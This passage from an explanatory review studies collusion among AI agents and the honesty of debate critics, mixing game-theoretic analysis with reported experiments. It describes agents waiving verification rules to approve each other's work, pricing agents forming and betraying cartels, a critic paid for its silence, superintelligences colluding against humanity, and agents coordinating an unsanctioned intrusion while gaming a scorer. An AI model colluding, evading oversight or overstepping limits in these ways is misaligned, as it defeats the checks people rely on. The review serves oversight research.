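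Anthropic ran three more copies of the market at the same time to compare models. In two of the four markets, including the one whose results counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Statistically significant |
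|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | No |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | No |

The average price was $20.05, so having the stronger model gained a buyer or seller about 12 or 13 percent of the average price. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $35 with Haiku. Opus asked for $60 and competing buyers pushed the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer talked it down. The percentage estimates could be somewhat too high, because they cover only completed sales and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

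The participants did not seem to notice any disadvantage. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. However, an average near 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Participants also ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had produced which. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. The survey is therefore too small to show whether people can notice the disadvantage, though an obvious one would probably have produced a wider split.

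The experiment was unusually realistic in that participants exchanged real goods, but they were colleagues who had volunteered, and some asked their agents to be nice. Agents acting for strangers or competing companies might be more likely to exploit weaker agents.

### Models, openings and instructions

In Project Deal, the stronger model got better terms, but both models came from the same developer. Liang and Xu found that this advantage doesn't hold between models from different developers. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's share of the surplus averaged 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen. The best Qwen model kept only 27 percent when selling to the best models from the other two companies, the weakest result of the three. A company could therefore lose money by putting a capable model in the wrong role.

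*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) also found large differences between models. It had 18 models buy goods from simulated suppliers and measured how much of the available price reduction each one obtained. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained 81 percent on average and Kimi K2.6 obtained 60 percent. Results varied about four times as much between models as between types of supplier. The suppliers that conceded least made up 11 percent of the honest suppliers but received less than 5 percent of the money spent with honest suppliers.

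In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents that received the other side's preferences understood them early and accurately but did not reliably get better deals. They made concessions the other side valued without asking for enough in return, and the opening offers largely determined the result. A sale in Project Deal shows how opening offers can determine the price. A seller's agent asked $75 for a broken folding bicycle, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled at $65. They split the difference between their opening offers, whereas the Nash solution would split the difference between the least the seller would take and the most the buyer would pay. An agent that always settles halfway between the opening offers can be exploited by anyone who starts with a more extreme number.

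The evidence on whether instructions affect how agents bargain seems contradictory. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later market in which agents traded books for employees, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. But Liang and Xu attribute 90 percent of the variation in how the surplus was divided to one part of the prompt, which stated how quickly each side's payoff shrank with delay. They also point to the central role of prompts in an international competition, which involved more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, according to MIT Sloan.

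These findings probably differ because the agents received different instructions. Asking for a tougher tone doesn't change an agent's goals, but telling it that waiting costs little gives it a reason to hold out. A company that loses money by waiting could still tell its agent that waiting costs little, which amounts to bluffing about its fallback. Both agents in the experiment took the stated cost of delay as fact, whereas a real opponent would have reason to doubt it.

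An agent also needs to know what the person it represents wants. In Project Deal, for example, one buyer ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned. In Project Swap, agents ranked ten books after a five-minute chat with each participant. They agreed with the participant's own ranking on 61 percent of pairs, while random guessing would agree on 50 percent. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their participants, not because they traded badly.

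AI models that bargain poorly may soon improve, because bargaining is easy to train. A program can calculate the reward from the final price, without a judge. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way captured 41 percent of the surplus when buying from GPT-5.4, a seller that was not used in its training. GPT-5.4 captured 18 percent when it was the buyer. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that Yale researchers also compared five leading models, but the university's announcement did not name the models or the winner.

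### Can trading partners criticise each other honestly?

All these experiments measure how well an agent serves its principal, the person or company it bargains for, and how the gains are split between principals. A critic in a debate has a different job, because the judge depends on it to point out flaws even when it would gain more by staying silent. None of the experiments included agents that could both trade and review each other's work, so they don't show whether such agents remain honest critics.

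The high rates of agreement are little evidence about this. In most of these markets, a principal gains from a reasonable deal, so an agent that accepts one is doing its job, whereas a critic that accepts payment to overlook a flaw harms the judge, who isn't part of the bargain. *TradeWar* comes closest to this, because a country that promises one supplier a larger share of its imports leaves less for the others. But those agents pursued their own countries' interests and had no duty to report anything.

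GPT-4o's habit of making generous offers is more of a concern. Qian and colleagues suggest that it may come from training on cooperative conversations, which rewards a model for avoiding conflict. If so, a critic with the same habit might drop a valid objection without being offered anything in return. This is conjecture, since the trading game involved no criticism. Training a critic to win debates could also remove the habit.

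Agents can also say false things while bargaining. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog explained its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person online. The false claim did no obvious harm, but it shows that an agent can close a deal for its principal and still be an unreliable source of facts.

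A fairly simple experiment could test whether trading resources weakens AI systems' criticism of one another. Two agents could trade computing time that both need, then review each other's programs, some of which contain known bugs. Some reviewers would depend on the program's author for their next trade, while others would trade with a different agent. If reviewers reported fewer of the bugs when they depended on the author, trade would have weakened their criticism, even if the agents had never discussed a deal.

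## Working out when debaters gain by helping each other

Two debaters have a reason to collude only if both can gain from it and each can rely on the other to keep its side of the deal.

### Why a constant-sum debate leaves nothing to share

Suppose a proposer has given a wrong answer, and the winner of the debate gets 1 while the loser gets 0. The proposer wins with probability 0.2 if the critic explains the flaw and 0.9 if the critic stays silent. Silence therefore lowers the critic's expected reward by 0.7 and raises the proposer's by the same amount. The proposer could transfer some reward to the critic in return for silence, but both can't gain from the deal, because the critic would need more than 0.7 and the proposer would lose by giving that much.

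Debaters don't gain by taking turns to let each other win. Suppose Alice and Bob swap roles every day, always propose wrong answers and agree never to criticise each other. Each earns 0.9 as proposer and 0.1 as critic, for a total of 1 over two days. With honest criticism, each would earn 0.2 as proposer and 0.8 as critic, which also totals 1. Threats of retaliation don't change this, because each player in a constant-sum game has a strategy that secures its equilibrium payoff whatever the other does, and it can use that strategy every day.

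This result assumes that both debaters weigh future rewards equally. Suppose Alice counts tomorrow's reward at half its value, while Bob counts it in full. If Bob stays silent today and Alice stays silent tomorrow, Alice gains 0.7 now and gives up 0.7 tomorrow, which she values at only 0.35. Bob breaks even, so if Alice gave up slightly more tomorrow, both would gain. Ordinary debate training gives debaters little opportunity for such a deal, because it rewards each response only for the verdict in its own debate.

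### What gives debaters a common interest

Some rules change the debaters' combined score. A draw that gives each side 0.5 keeps the total at 1, but if a draw gives each side 0.6, two evenly matched debaters both gain by agreeing to one. Shared penalties have a similar effect. A developer who wants short debates might deduct 0.1 from both sides for every round. Debaters who would otherwise argue for four rounds can then each avoid losing 0.3 by stopping after the first, even if the critic's best objection would have come in the third. A penalty on only one player, such as the deduction for long critiques in the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, is less of a problem because that player can avoid it without the other's help.

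Those training runs also used one model for both roles. If each copy cared about the other's reward as much as its own, a critic would lose nothing by staying silent, because the two rewards add up to 1 whoever wins. The copies would have no reason to collude or compete, so even a slight preference for one verdict could decide the debate. Training partly counteracts this by reinforcing the critiques that win votes.

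### The price of a critic's silence

Outside goals and side payments do the most damage together. Suppose the proposer gains an extra 0.5 if the judge accepts its wrong answer, perhaps because the answer is a plan that would give it more computing time. Winning is now worth 1.5 to the proposer, so the critic's silence is worth 0.7 × 1.5, or 1.05. The critic still loses only 0.7 by staying silent. Any payment to the critic between 0.7 and 1.05 makes both better off, and the Nash solution sets it at 0.875, halfway between the two.

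The surplus of 0.35 is the change in the probability of winning, 0.7, multiplied by the outside value, 0.5. It doesn't depend on the debate's reward for winning, so a developer can't prevent the deal by raising that reward. If the winner got 10 instead of 1, the critic would lose 7 by staying silent and the proposer would gain 7.35, which leaves the same 0.35 to share.

Making payments harder does work. If more than a third of every payment is lost on the way, the proposer must spend more than 1.05 to get 0.7 to the critic. Audits can also help. Suppose auditors catch 10 percent of the wrong answers that the judge accepts, and fine the proposer for each one they catch. A fine above 5 then costs the proposer more than 0.5 on average per accepted wrong answer, which cancels the outside value of acceptance.

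The two sides also need to trust each other. If the proposer pays first, the critic can take the payment and expose the flaw anyway. If the critic stays silent first, the proposer has no reason to pay. A one-off deal therefore needs some way to bind both sides.

### Agents that grade each other's work

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate without a binding agreement. This is a bigger danger when they grade each other's work, because no judge divides a fixed reward between them. Suppose Alice and Bob each submit flawed work and each decides whether to accept the other's.

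| | Bob accepts | Bob reports the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Alice accepts | 3 each | Alice 1, Bob 4 |
| Alice reports the flaws | Alice 4, Bob 1 | 2 each |

If the debaters meet only once, each does better by reporting, whatever the other does. They end up with 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if neither had reported. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the developer wants both debaters to report, even though that leaves them worse off.

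Now suppose they meet again and again, and both follow a strategy of permanent retaliation. Each accepts the other's work until the other reports a flaw, and from then on reports every flaw it finds. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of reward in the next round. Colluding forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). An agent that breaks the deal gets 4 now and 2 in every later round. Collusion holds if

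3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. The discount factor can also stand for the chance of meeting again, so a developer can weaken collusion by changing the pairs often.

Another remedy is a bounty for reporting a colluding partner. At a discount factor of 0.9, collusion is worth 30 and betrayal is worth 4 + 18 = 22, so the bounty must exceed 8, four times the per-round payoff from honest checking. At 0.99, it must exceed 98. However, the agents could exploit a large bounty by planting flaws, taking turns reporting them and splitting the money.

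The calculation shows that collusion can last, but not that it will start, because two agents that report every flaw from the beginning are also in equilibrium. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes more generally that repeating a game or linking it to others may make cooperation an equilibrium, if the players have suitable expectations of each other. The paper treats this as something to encourage, but the same mechanism protects reviewers who have agreed to overlook each other's mistakes.

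### Programs that can read each other

Agents that meet only once could still rely on a promise if they could read the code that will carry it out. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing only their own program.

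One simple program for the grading game accepts the other side's work if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise reports the flaws. Two copies earn 3 each, while a player who submits any other program has its flaws reported and gets at most 2. Mutual acceptance is therefore stable in a single round. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain a wide range of outcomes this way, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure alone. In a constant-sum game, no outcome gives both players more than they could secure alone, so debaters gain nothing by reading each other's code unless they also have something outside the verdict to share.

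Requiring an exact copy is fragile, since changing one character ends the cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a more flexible program. In the grading game, it would accept only if it found a proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will accept. If k is large enough, two such programs both find a proof and cooperate, even though each seems to be stuck waiting for a proof about the other. Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science students and faculty about this case, and about 95 percent guessed that the search would fail.

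The explanation is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, that applies to proofs of limited length. Roughly, if a system can prove that a short proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. Here, a proof that both programs will accept would cause both to accept. To avoid an endless chain of programs reasoning about each other, the argument uses a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate."

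How cooperative a program looks is a poor guide to what it will do. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, even though each looks more cooperative, because a proof of defection is just as self-fulfilling as a proof of cooperation.

Searching through every possible proof would take far too long, but two agents that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. Programs can also simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and responds to the result. If that probability is 0.1, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after about ten steps on average. With three players, each simulation starts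 1.8 new ones on average, so the number grows exponentially. Even with two players, programs of this type can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

Real systems would usually see only part of each other's workings. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), partly motivated by collusion in debate, extends the theory to this case. It proves that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the stable outcomes are the same as in the original game, at least when players don't choose their programs at random. In the grading game, both players would then report the flaws.

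They then had eight programs play a prisoner's dilemma with varying amounts of information about each other. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that this information removed. One set of programs cooperated only when they were at least 80 percent sure of facing an opponent they would cooperate with. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it as the more successful programs spread. Programs that needed only 50 percent confidence cooperated fully from a transparency of 0.14.

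A developer can't use these numbers as safe limits for language models, because they come from eight short programs and depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not at a single threshold. The experiment does suggest that a small increase in the information debaters have about each other could matter a great deal. Two copies of one model may already have a lot of this information, because each can predict the other by working out what it would do in the other's place.

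### Whether very capable systems would collude

Very capable systems might learn to verify one another's promises even if current models can't. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that setting AI systems against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code. In his main example, one system designs nanotechnology and another checks the design. The designer secretly wants to make as many staples as possible, and the checker wants paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants, and the checker only has to verify the commitment.

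In another version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design, and the checker can see that this superintelligence will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. People can't join such deals because they can't reason reliably about the code. Yudkowsky therefore expects 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

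This is the silent critic case again, with an enormous outside value and a promise both sides can check. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* suggests that the systems might not need to read each other's code. If some ways of reasoning are better than others, very capable systems would all arrive at the better ones, and each could predict the others from its own conclusions.

The program-equilibrium theorems support only part of this argument. They cover programs that run exactly as written and whose behaviour can be proved by other programs. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that such programs are very different from language models, and nobody has shown that one neural network can verify another's promise about the distant future. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium even when programs can read each other in full. Yudkowsky assumes that sufficient intelligence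 will overcome these obstacles, which is possible but unproved.

Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, restates an earlier argument that developers can readily prevent collusion. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and know that they are in this situation. To prevent it, Drexler proposes using many competing proposers and critics with different training and objectives, narrow channels between them, and fixed models that treat each question as a single decision. If collusion requires every critic to take part, one honest critic can expose it. Drexler claims that some arrangements resist collusion, so examples of arrangements that don't resist it do not refute the claim.

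In the silent critic example, adding a second critic can stop the proposer from making a deal for silence. Suppose whatever the proposer doesn't win goes to the critics who object, or to both equally if neither does. If both stay silent, they get 0.05 each. A critic that objects alone gets 0.8, so the proposer has to offer each of them 0.75 to stay silent. That comes to 1.5, but their silence is worth only 1.05 to the proposer, so the deal fails.

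Binding commitments would make the deal work. If each critic can promise to stay silent on condition that the other does too, a critic that refuses can no longer object alone, because the other will also object and each will get 0.4. Each critic gives up only 0.35 by staying silent, and the proposer can pay them the total of 0.7. The deal would also work without binding promises if the proposer had a larger outside value for acceptance. With an extra 100 instead of 0.5, it could pay off 88 critics one by one.

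Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether AI systems could make conditional promises that other systems can verify. Yudkowsky assumes that very capable systems could, and Drexler assumes that developers can prevent this while keeping the systems useful. Drexler's argument also requires critics that differ from one another. If each of ten critics would accept a bribe with probability 0.7, the chance that all ten accept is about 3 percent if they decide independently, but 70 percent if they are copies that always decide alike.

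Standard debate is a poor example of Drexler's approach. It usually uses two copies of one model, which read each other's arguments and may train together over thousands of debates. Even if Drexler is right about large and varied groups, his argument offers little reassurance about a single pair.

### Mistakes that look like collusion

A critic may also miss a flaw because it has the same blind spot as the proposer. As with collusion, the judge then sees a wrong answer with no serious objection. But a bounty for reporting flaws can't make a critic report one that it doesn't recognise.

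Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will often agree just because both are usually right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent. Suppose they actually agree on 95 percent. An older measure of similarity divides the excess agreement by the largest possible excess, which gives (95 − 82)/(100 − 82), or about 0.72. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to use the models' stated probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

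In one study, nine models judged the answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because better models also resembled the better judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent.

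Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Their data cover models from 2024, so they don't show whether the trend has continued. If it has, finding critics that make different mistakes will be hardest among the strongest models. Using different models can reduce both shared mistakes and collusion, but changing the rewards addresses only collusion.

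### When two debaters act as one

Debaters can collude without making an explicit deal, so looking for suspicious messages isn't enough. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test based on behaviour. A group counts as a collective agent if treating it as a single agent with a goal correctly predicts what it does, including after someone changes its circumstances. To apply the test, a researcher builds a detailed causal model of the individual agents and a simpler one with a single agent in their place. Corresponding changes to the two models must produce matching results.

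The first example is a common reinforcement learning design with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic's job is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, not to argue with anyone. The actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part aims at the actual reward, but together they behave like one agent that does. If the environment changes so that a different action brings more reward, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to that action.

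A simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens shows that how much a country acts like a single agent can depend on its voting rule, even with the same citizens. Citizens voted on how much pollution their country would allow. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new results by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing had changed, this method cut the prediction error by 88.6 percent when the median vote decided, but made the predictions 9.3 percent worse when a randomly chosen citizen decided.

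Anything can be described as maximising a quantity that never changes, so Jørgensen and colleagues exclude such trivial cases. In a constant-sum debate, the sum of the two debaters' rewards never changes. So if the pair acts as one agent in a meaningful sense, it must be pursuing something other than their total reward.

The researchers also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members' strategies stay the same no matter how the rest of the system changes, provided the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group acts. They suggest that results like this could help rule out collusion in debate. This one would be hard to use during training, because debaters are then adapting to the rewards and to each other.

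The same approach could help a developer tell collusion from a shared blind spot. In the silent critic example, the developer could remove the proposer's outside interest in having its answer accepted. The deal would then no longer be worthwhile, so a critic that had been staying silent for payment should start reporting the flaw, while one that had never noticed it would stay silent. But the developer first has to know what the proposer wants, and a debater with a hidden goal would have good reason not to reveal it.

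## What experiments show about collusion and its prevention

In the experiments closest to debate, AI agents decide whether to approve each other's work, as a critic would. Both agents can gain from the same verdict, which debaters cannot. None of the experiments described here offered a critic a side payment in a constant-sum debate, so they mostly show what happens when rewards are not opposed.

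### Agents that approve each other's work unchecked

In *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang had pairs of agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent does its own task, such as deciding whether a program has a bug. The two then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the complete log of what the other did. But a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters and the messages can carry only about 1,000, so an agent that follows the rule must reject. Luo, Fu and colleagues describe this game and build on it in *PROVE* (2026).

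The scoring favours accepting. Both agents get 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct, so they have the same interests. If a partner's work is correct 87 percent of the time, accepting it unseen earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. An agent that follows the rule also learns after most episodes that its verdict was wrong.

The reward encouraged the agents to collude, although nobody told them to. Across ten models, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6 percent of runs. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for testing, this happened in 14 percent of episodes with Gemma 4 31B and 85 percent with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and colluded in 82 percent of episodes. Greater ability can add to the pressure to collude, because an agent that follows the rule is told it was wrong more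 often when its partners are right more often.

Some pairs of agents openly agreed to waive the rule. In others, one agent first convinced itself in its private notes not to follow the rule. Of 100 Qwen3.6 agents, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it.

The approvals were worthless as a check. In Luo and colleagues' runs with Qwen3.6-27B, the agents accepted about 71 percent of the correct work and 81 percent of the incorrect work, though only 26 pieces of work were incorrect. Calling this collusion may seem harsh, since accepting work that is probably correct is a sensible response to a rule nobody can satisfy.

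### What ends collusion once it has formed

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used a shorter version of the game, with only code-checking tasks, to test what keeps collusion going. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs of agents once both had accepted each other's work twice, then resumed every history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted without the log over the next three to five episodes.

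| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, over four episodes | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Fine for accepting without the log, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same fine, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
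| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, both memories wiped | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs that never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was needed to start collusion but not to sustain it. With a partner who is right 87 percent of the time, the 10-point fine lowers the average return from accepting to −1.3 points, below the 1.3 points for rejecting. The agents had only four episodes to notice this, and most kept accepting. Naming the violation in an audit message had a clear effect on GPT-6-Luna but a much smaller one on the other two models.

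When the reward had stopped, replacing one agent ended joint acceptance because the newcomer always followed the rule, but the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73, 99 and 56 percent of its verdicts (in the order of the table). That would be enough to do harm wherever a single approval lets work through. When the reward continued, the newcomers learned to accept unverified work too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new.

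Deleting only part of the agents' memory did not reliably stop collusion. Cahyono deleted the past messages, the private notes and the reasons given for verdicts, one at a time, and collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. The exception was GPT-6-Luna, which stopped colluding when it lost the past messages.

The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, then planted faults in one agent's work. Pairs that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases, about the same as agents with no memory of colluding. Cahyono had the advantage of knowing the cause, having built it into the game, whereas someone working on a deployed system would first have to find it.

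These results may overstate how persistent collusion is, because they include only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes. The type of task also matters. In a small test with database searches, telling GPT-6-Luna that the reward had stopped reduced collusion to 1 of 25 episodes.

The agents' cooperation was also narrow. They had learned to accept summaries, but they did not lie to protect each other. In another test, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the log had arrived, and an honest "no" reduced the partner's score by 10 points. The colluding agents answered honestly all 60 times. The test did not cover a critic that has taken a payment for its silence and would therefore have a reason to lie.

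### Private channels between cooperating agents

Collusion can also mean that some members of a team serve themselves at the team's expense. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested for this in simulated teams that scheduled meetings, assigned software tasks or transferred hospital patients. All the agents were supposed to maximise the team's total reward. The researchers gave two of them a private channel and measured whether the pair then gained relative to the others. A model also read the messages and rated them for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

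In one version, the researchers told the pair to maximise their own combined reward. The pair gained an advantage with 15 of the 19 models, and the collusion rating rose by at least one point with 15. In the other version, the pair had a private channel but no such instruction. They gained an advantage with 11 models, and the rating rose by at least one point with only two.

The evidence for spontaneous collusion here is weak. If the private channel made no difference, chance alone would put the pair ahead with at least 11 of 19 models about a third of the time. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel. In the private message they print from an uninstructed pair, one agent suggests, as a good teammate would, that they avoid duplicate tasks to cover more ground.

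The instructed version gives more evidence of what colluders can achieve. In the hospital simulation, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources met their goals more reliably than pairs of ordinary departments. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but didn't act on it, so reading messages alone would have overstated the damage. Neither version resembles a debate, because the team shares one goal and no agent is rewarded for exposing the pair.

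### Pricing agents

Economists studied collusion between programs before language models could trade. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated a market in which simple learning programs set prices by trial and error. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, as Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) recount in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. That kind of collusion is fragile because each program adapts to one particular rival and has to start learning again when it faces a new one.

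*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) uses language models in a similar market. Two firms each pay $1 per unit and choose their prices at the same time. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's, each charges about $1.47 and earns 22.30 per period. If they act as one monopoly, each charges about $1.93 and earns 33.75. Both firms can therefore gain at the customers' expense, whereas two debaters in a constant-sum game can't both gain.

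The paper measures collusion by profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive profit (22.30) and 1 at the monopoly profit (33.75). Two copies of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, were told only to maximise profit. Their instructions didn't mention collusion, though colluding would increase their profit. They earned 27.36 each, for a gain of (27.36 − 22.30)/(33.75 − 22.30), or 0.44.

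| Instruction or measure | Average price | Profit gain, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| Also told that behaviour will be monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| Also told that reasoning will be monitored | $1.72 | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
| Also told that both will be monitored | $1.57 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |
| Maximise profit but avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 ± 0.28 |
| Fines set by another copy of the model | $1.64 | 0.39 ± 0.22 |
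| Steering the model internally | $1.49 | 0.01 ± 0.04 |

Announcing that behaviour would be monitored lowered the average gain, but the margins of error overlap and the firms still earned more than they would under competition. Announcing that reasoning would be monitored made no difference. Telling the firms to avoid collusion lowered their profits, but customers paid more than before because the model priced badly. The same kind of instruction worked better with GPT-5.4.

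A high price alone is poor evidence of coordination. In a pilot by Cahyono, new firms run by GPT-6-Luna set their first prices above the monopoly price, before they had any history with a rival. Replacing one of two colluding firms raised prices instead of restoring competition.

An explicit agreement is the clearest sign of coordination. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but firms with identical costs would also charge identical prices under competition, so it matters whether the matching prices were above the competitive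 level.

The research company Andon Labs runs longer simulations in which agents manage competing vending machines at one location. These agents often made deals at the customers' expense, whereas the agents in Project Deal made trades their principals wanted. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the later Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

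Many of these agreements did not last. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for a bottle that cost it $1.50, then immediately charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also proposed price floors even after recognising that fixing prices could break US antitrust law.

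The rules of the simulation may explain both the cartels and the betrayals. According to a prompt quoted in the online notes *Andon Labs*, the agents are competing and the less profitable ones risk being shut down. A cartel raises everyone's profit, but an agent can improve its own rank by cheating on it. This simulation is closer to a debate than the other markets are, because an agent can rise in rank only if another falls, though the agents could still earn more by cooperating.

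Training probably matters too. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites Anthropic's explanation that Claude lied, made threats and formed cartels because of its training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. Anderson writes that these behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, but Andon Labs still found some cartels.

### Opposed rewards and rewards for evidence

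In all these cases, the agents could raise their rewards together. This fits the theory that opposed rewards remove a motive to collude, but doesn't test it, because the experiments didn't compare shared and opposed rewards in the same task. The constant-sum training runs by Kenton and colleagues offer indirect support. The critics in those runs tended to attack too much rather than too little, but they had nothing outside the debate to trade.

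Where agents check each other's work, a developer could keep rewarding correct verdicts and add a penalty for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be. Suppose accepting earns 1 if the work is right and −(1 + λ) if it is wrong, while rejecting earns −1 if the work is right and 1 if it is wrong. If a partner is right with probability p, accepting without evidence pays unless

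λ ≥ (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The penalty λ must be at least about 11 when p = 0.87 and at least 36 when p = 0.95, so a penalty that works today could stop working as the agents improve.

Their own method bases an agent's reward on whether it has the evidence to support its verdict. An agent with the complete log earns 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it earns 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, even if the work is correct. After 192 training games, the share of episodes in which both Qwen3.6-27B agents accepted without the log fell from 65 to 1 percent. The agents solved about as many of their own tasks as before, and they still accepted 92 percent of the time when they received the log. A trained agent paired with an untrained partner also rarely accepted without the log, doing so in 8.5 percent of its verdicts.

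This is the strongest result so far for training against collusion, but Luo and colleagues tested the method only in variants of the same game, and it used known correct answers. Part of the method could still work for debate, because a program doesn't need the correct answer to check whether a judge received the required evidence.

### Rules that agents can follow

Cahyono's repaired channel is good evidence for giving agents rules they can follow, and a real incident supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during an internal cybersecurity evaluation coordinated an intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, without being told to. According to Luo and colleagues, the research organisation METR found that the agents were trying to make the scoring program pass tasks that had no solution.

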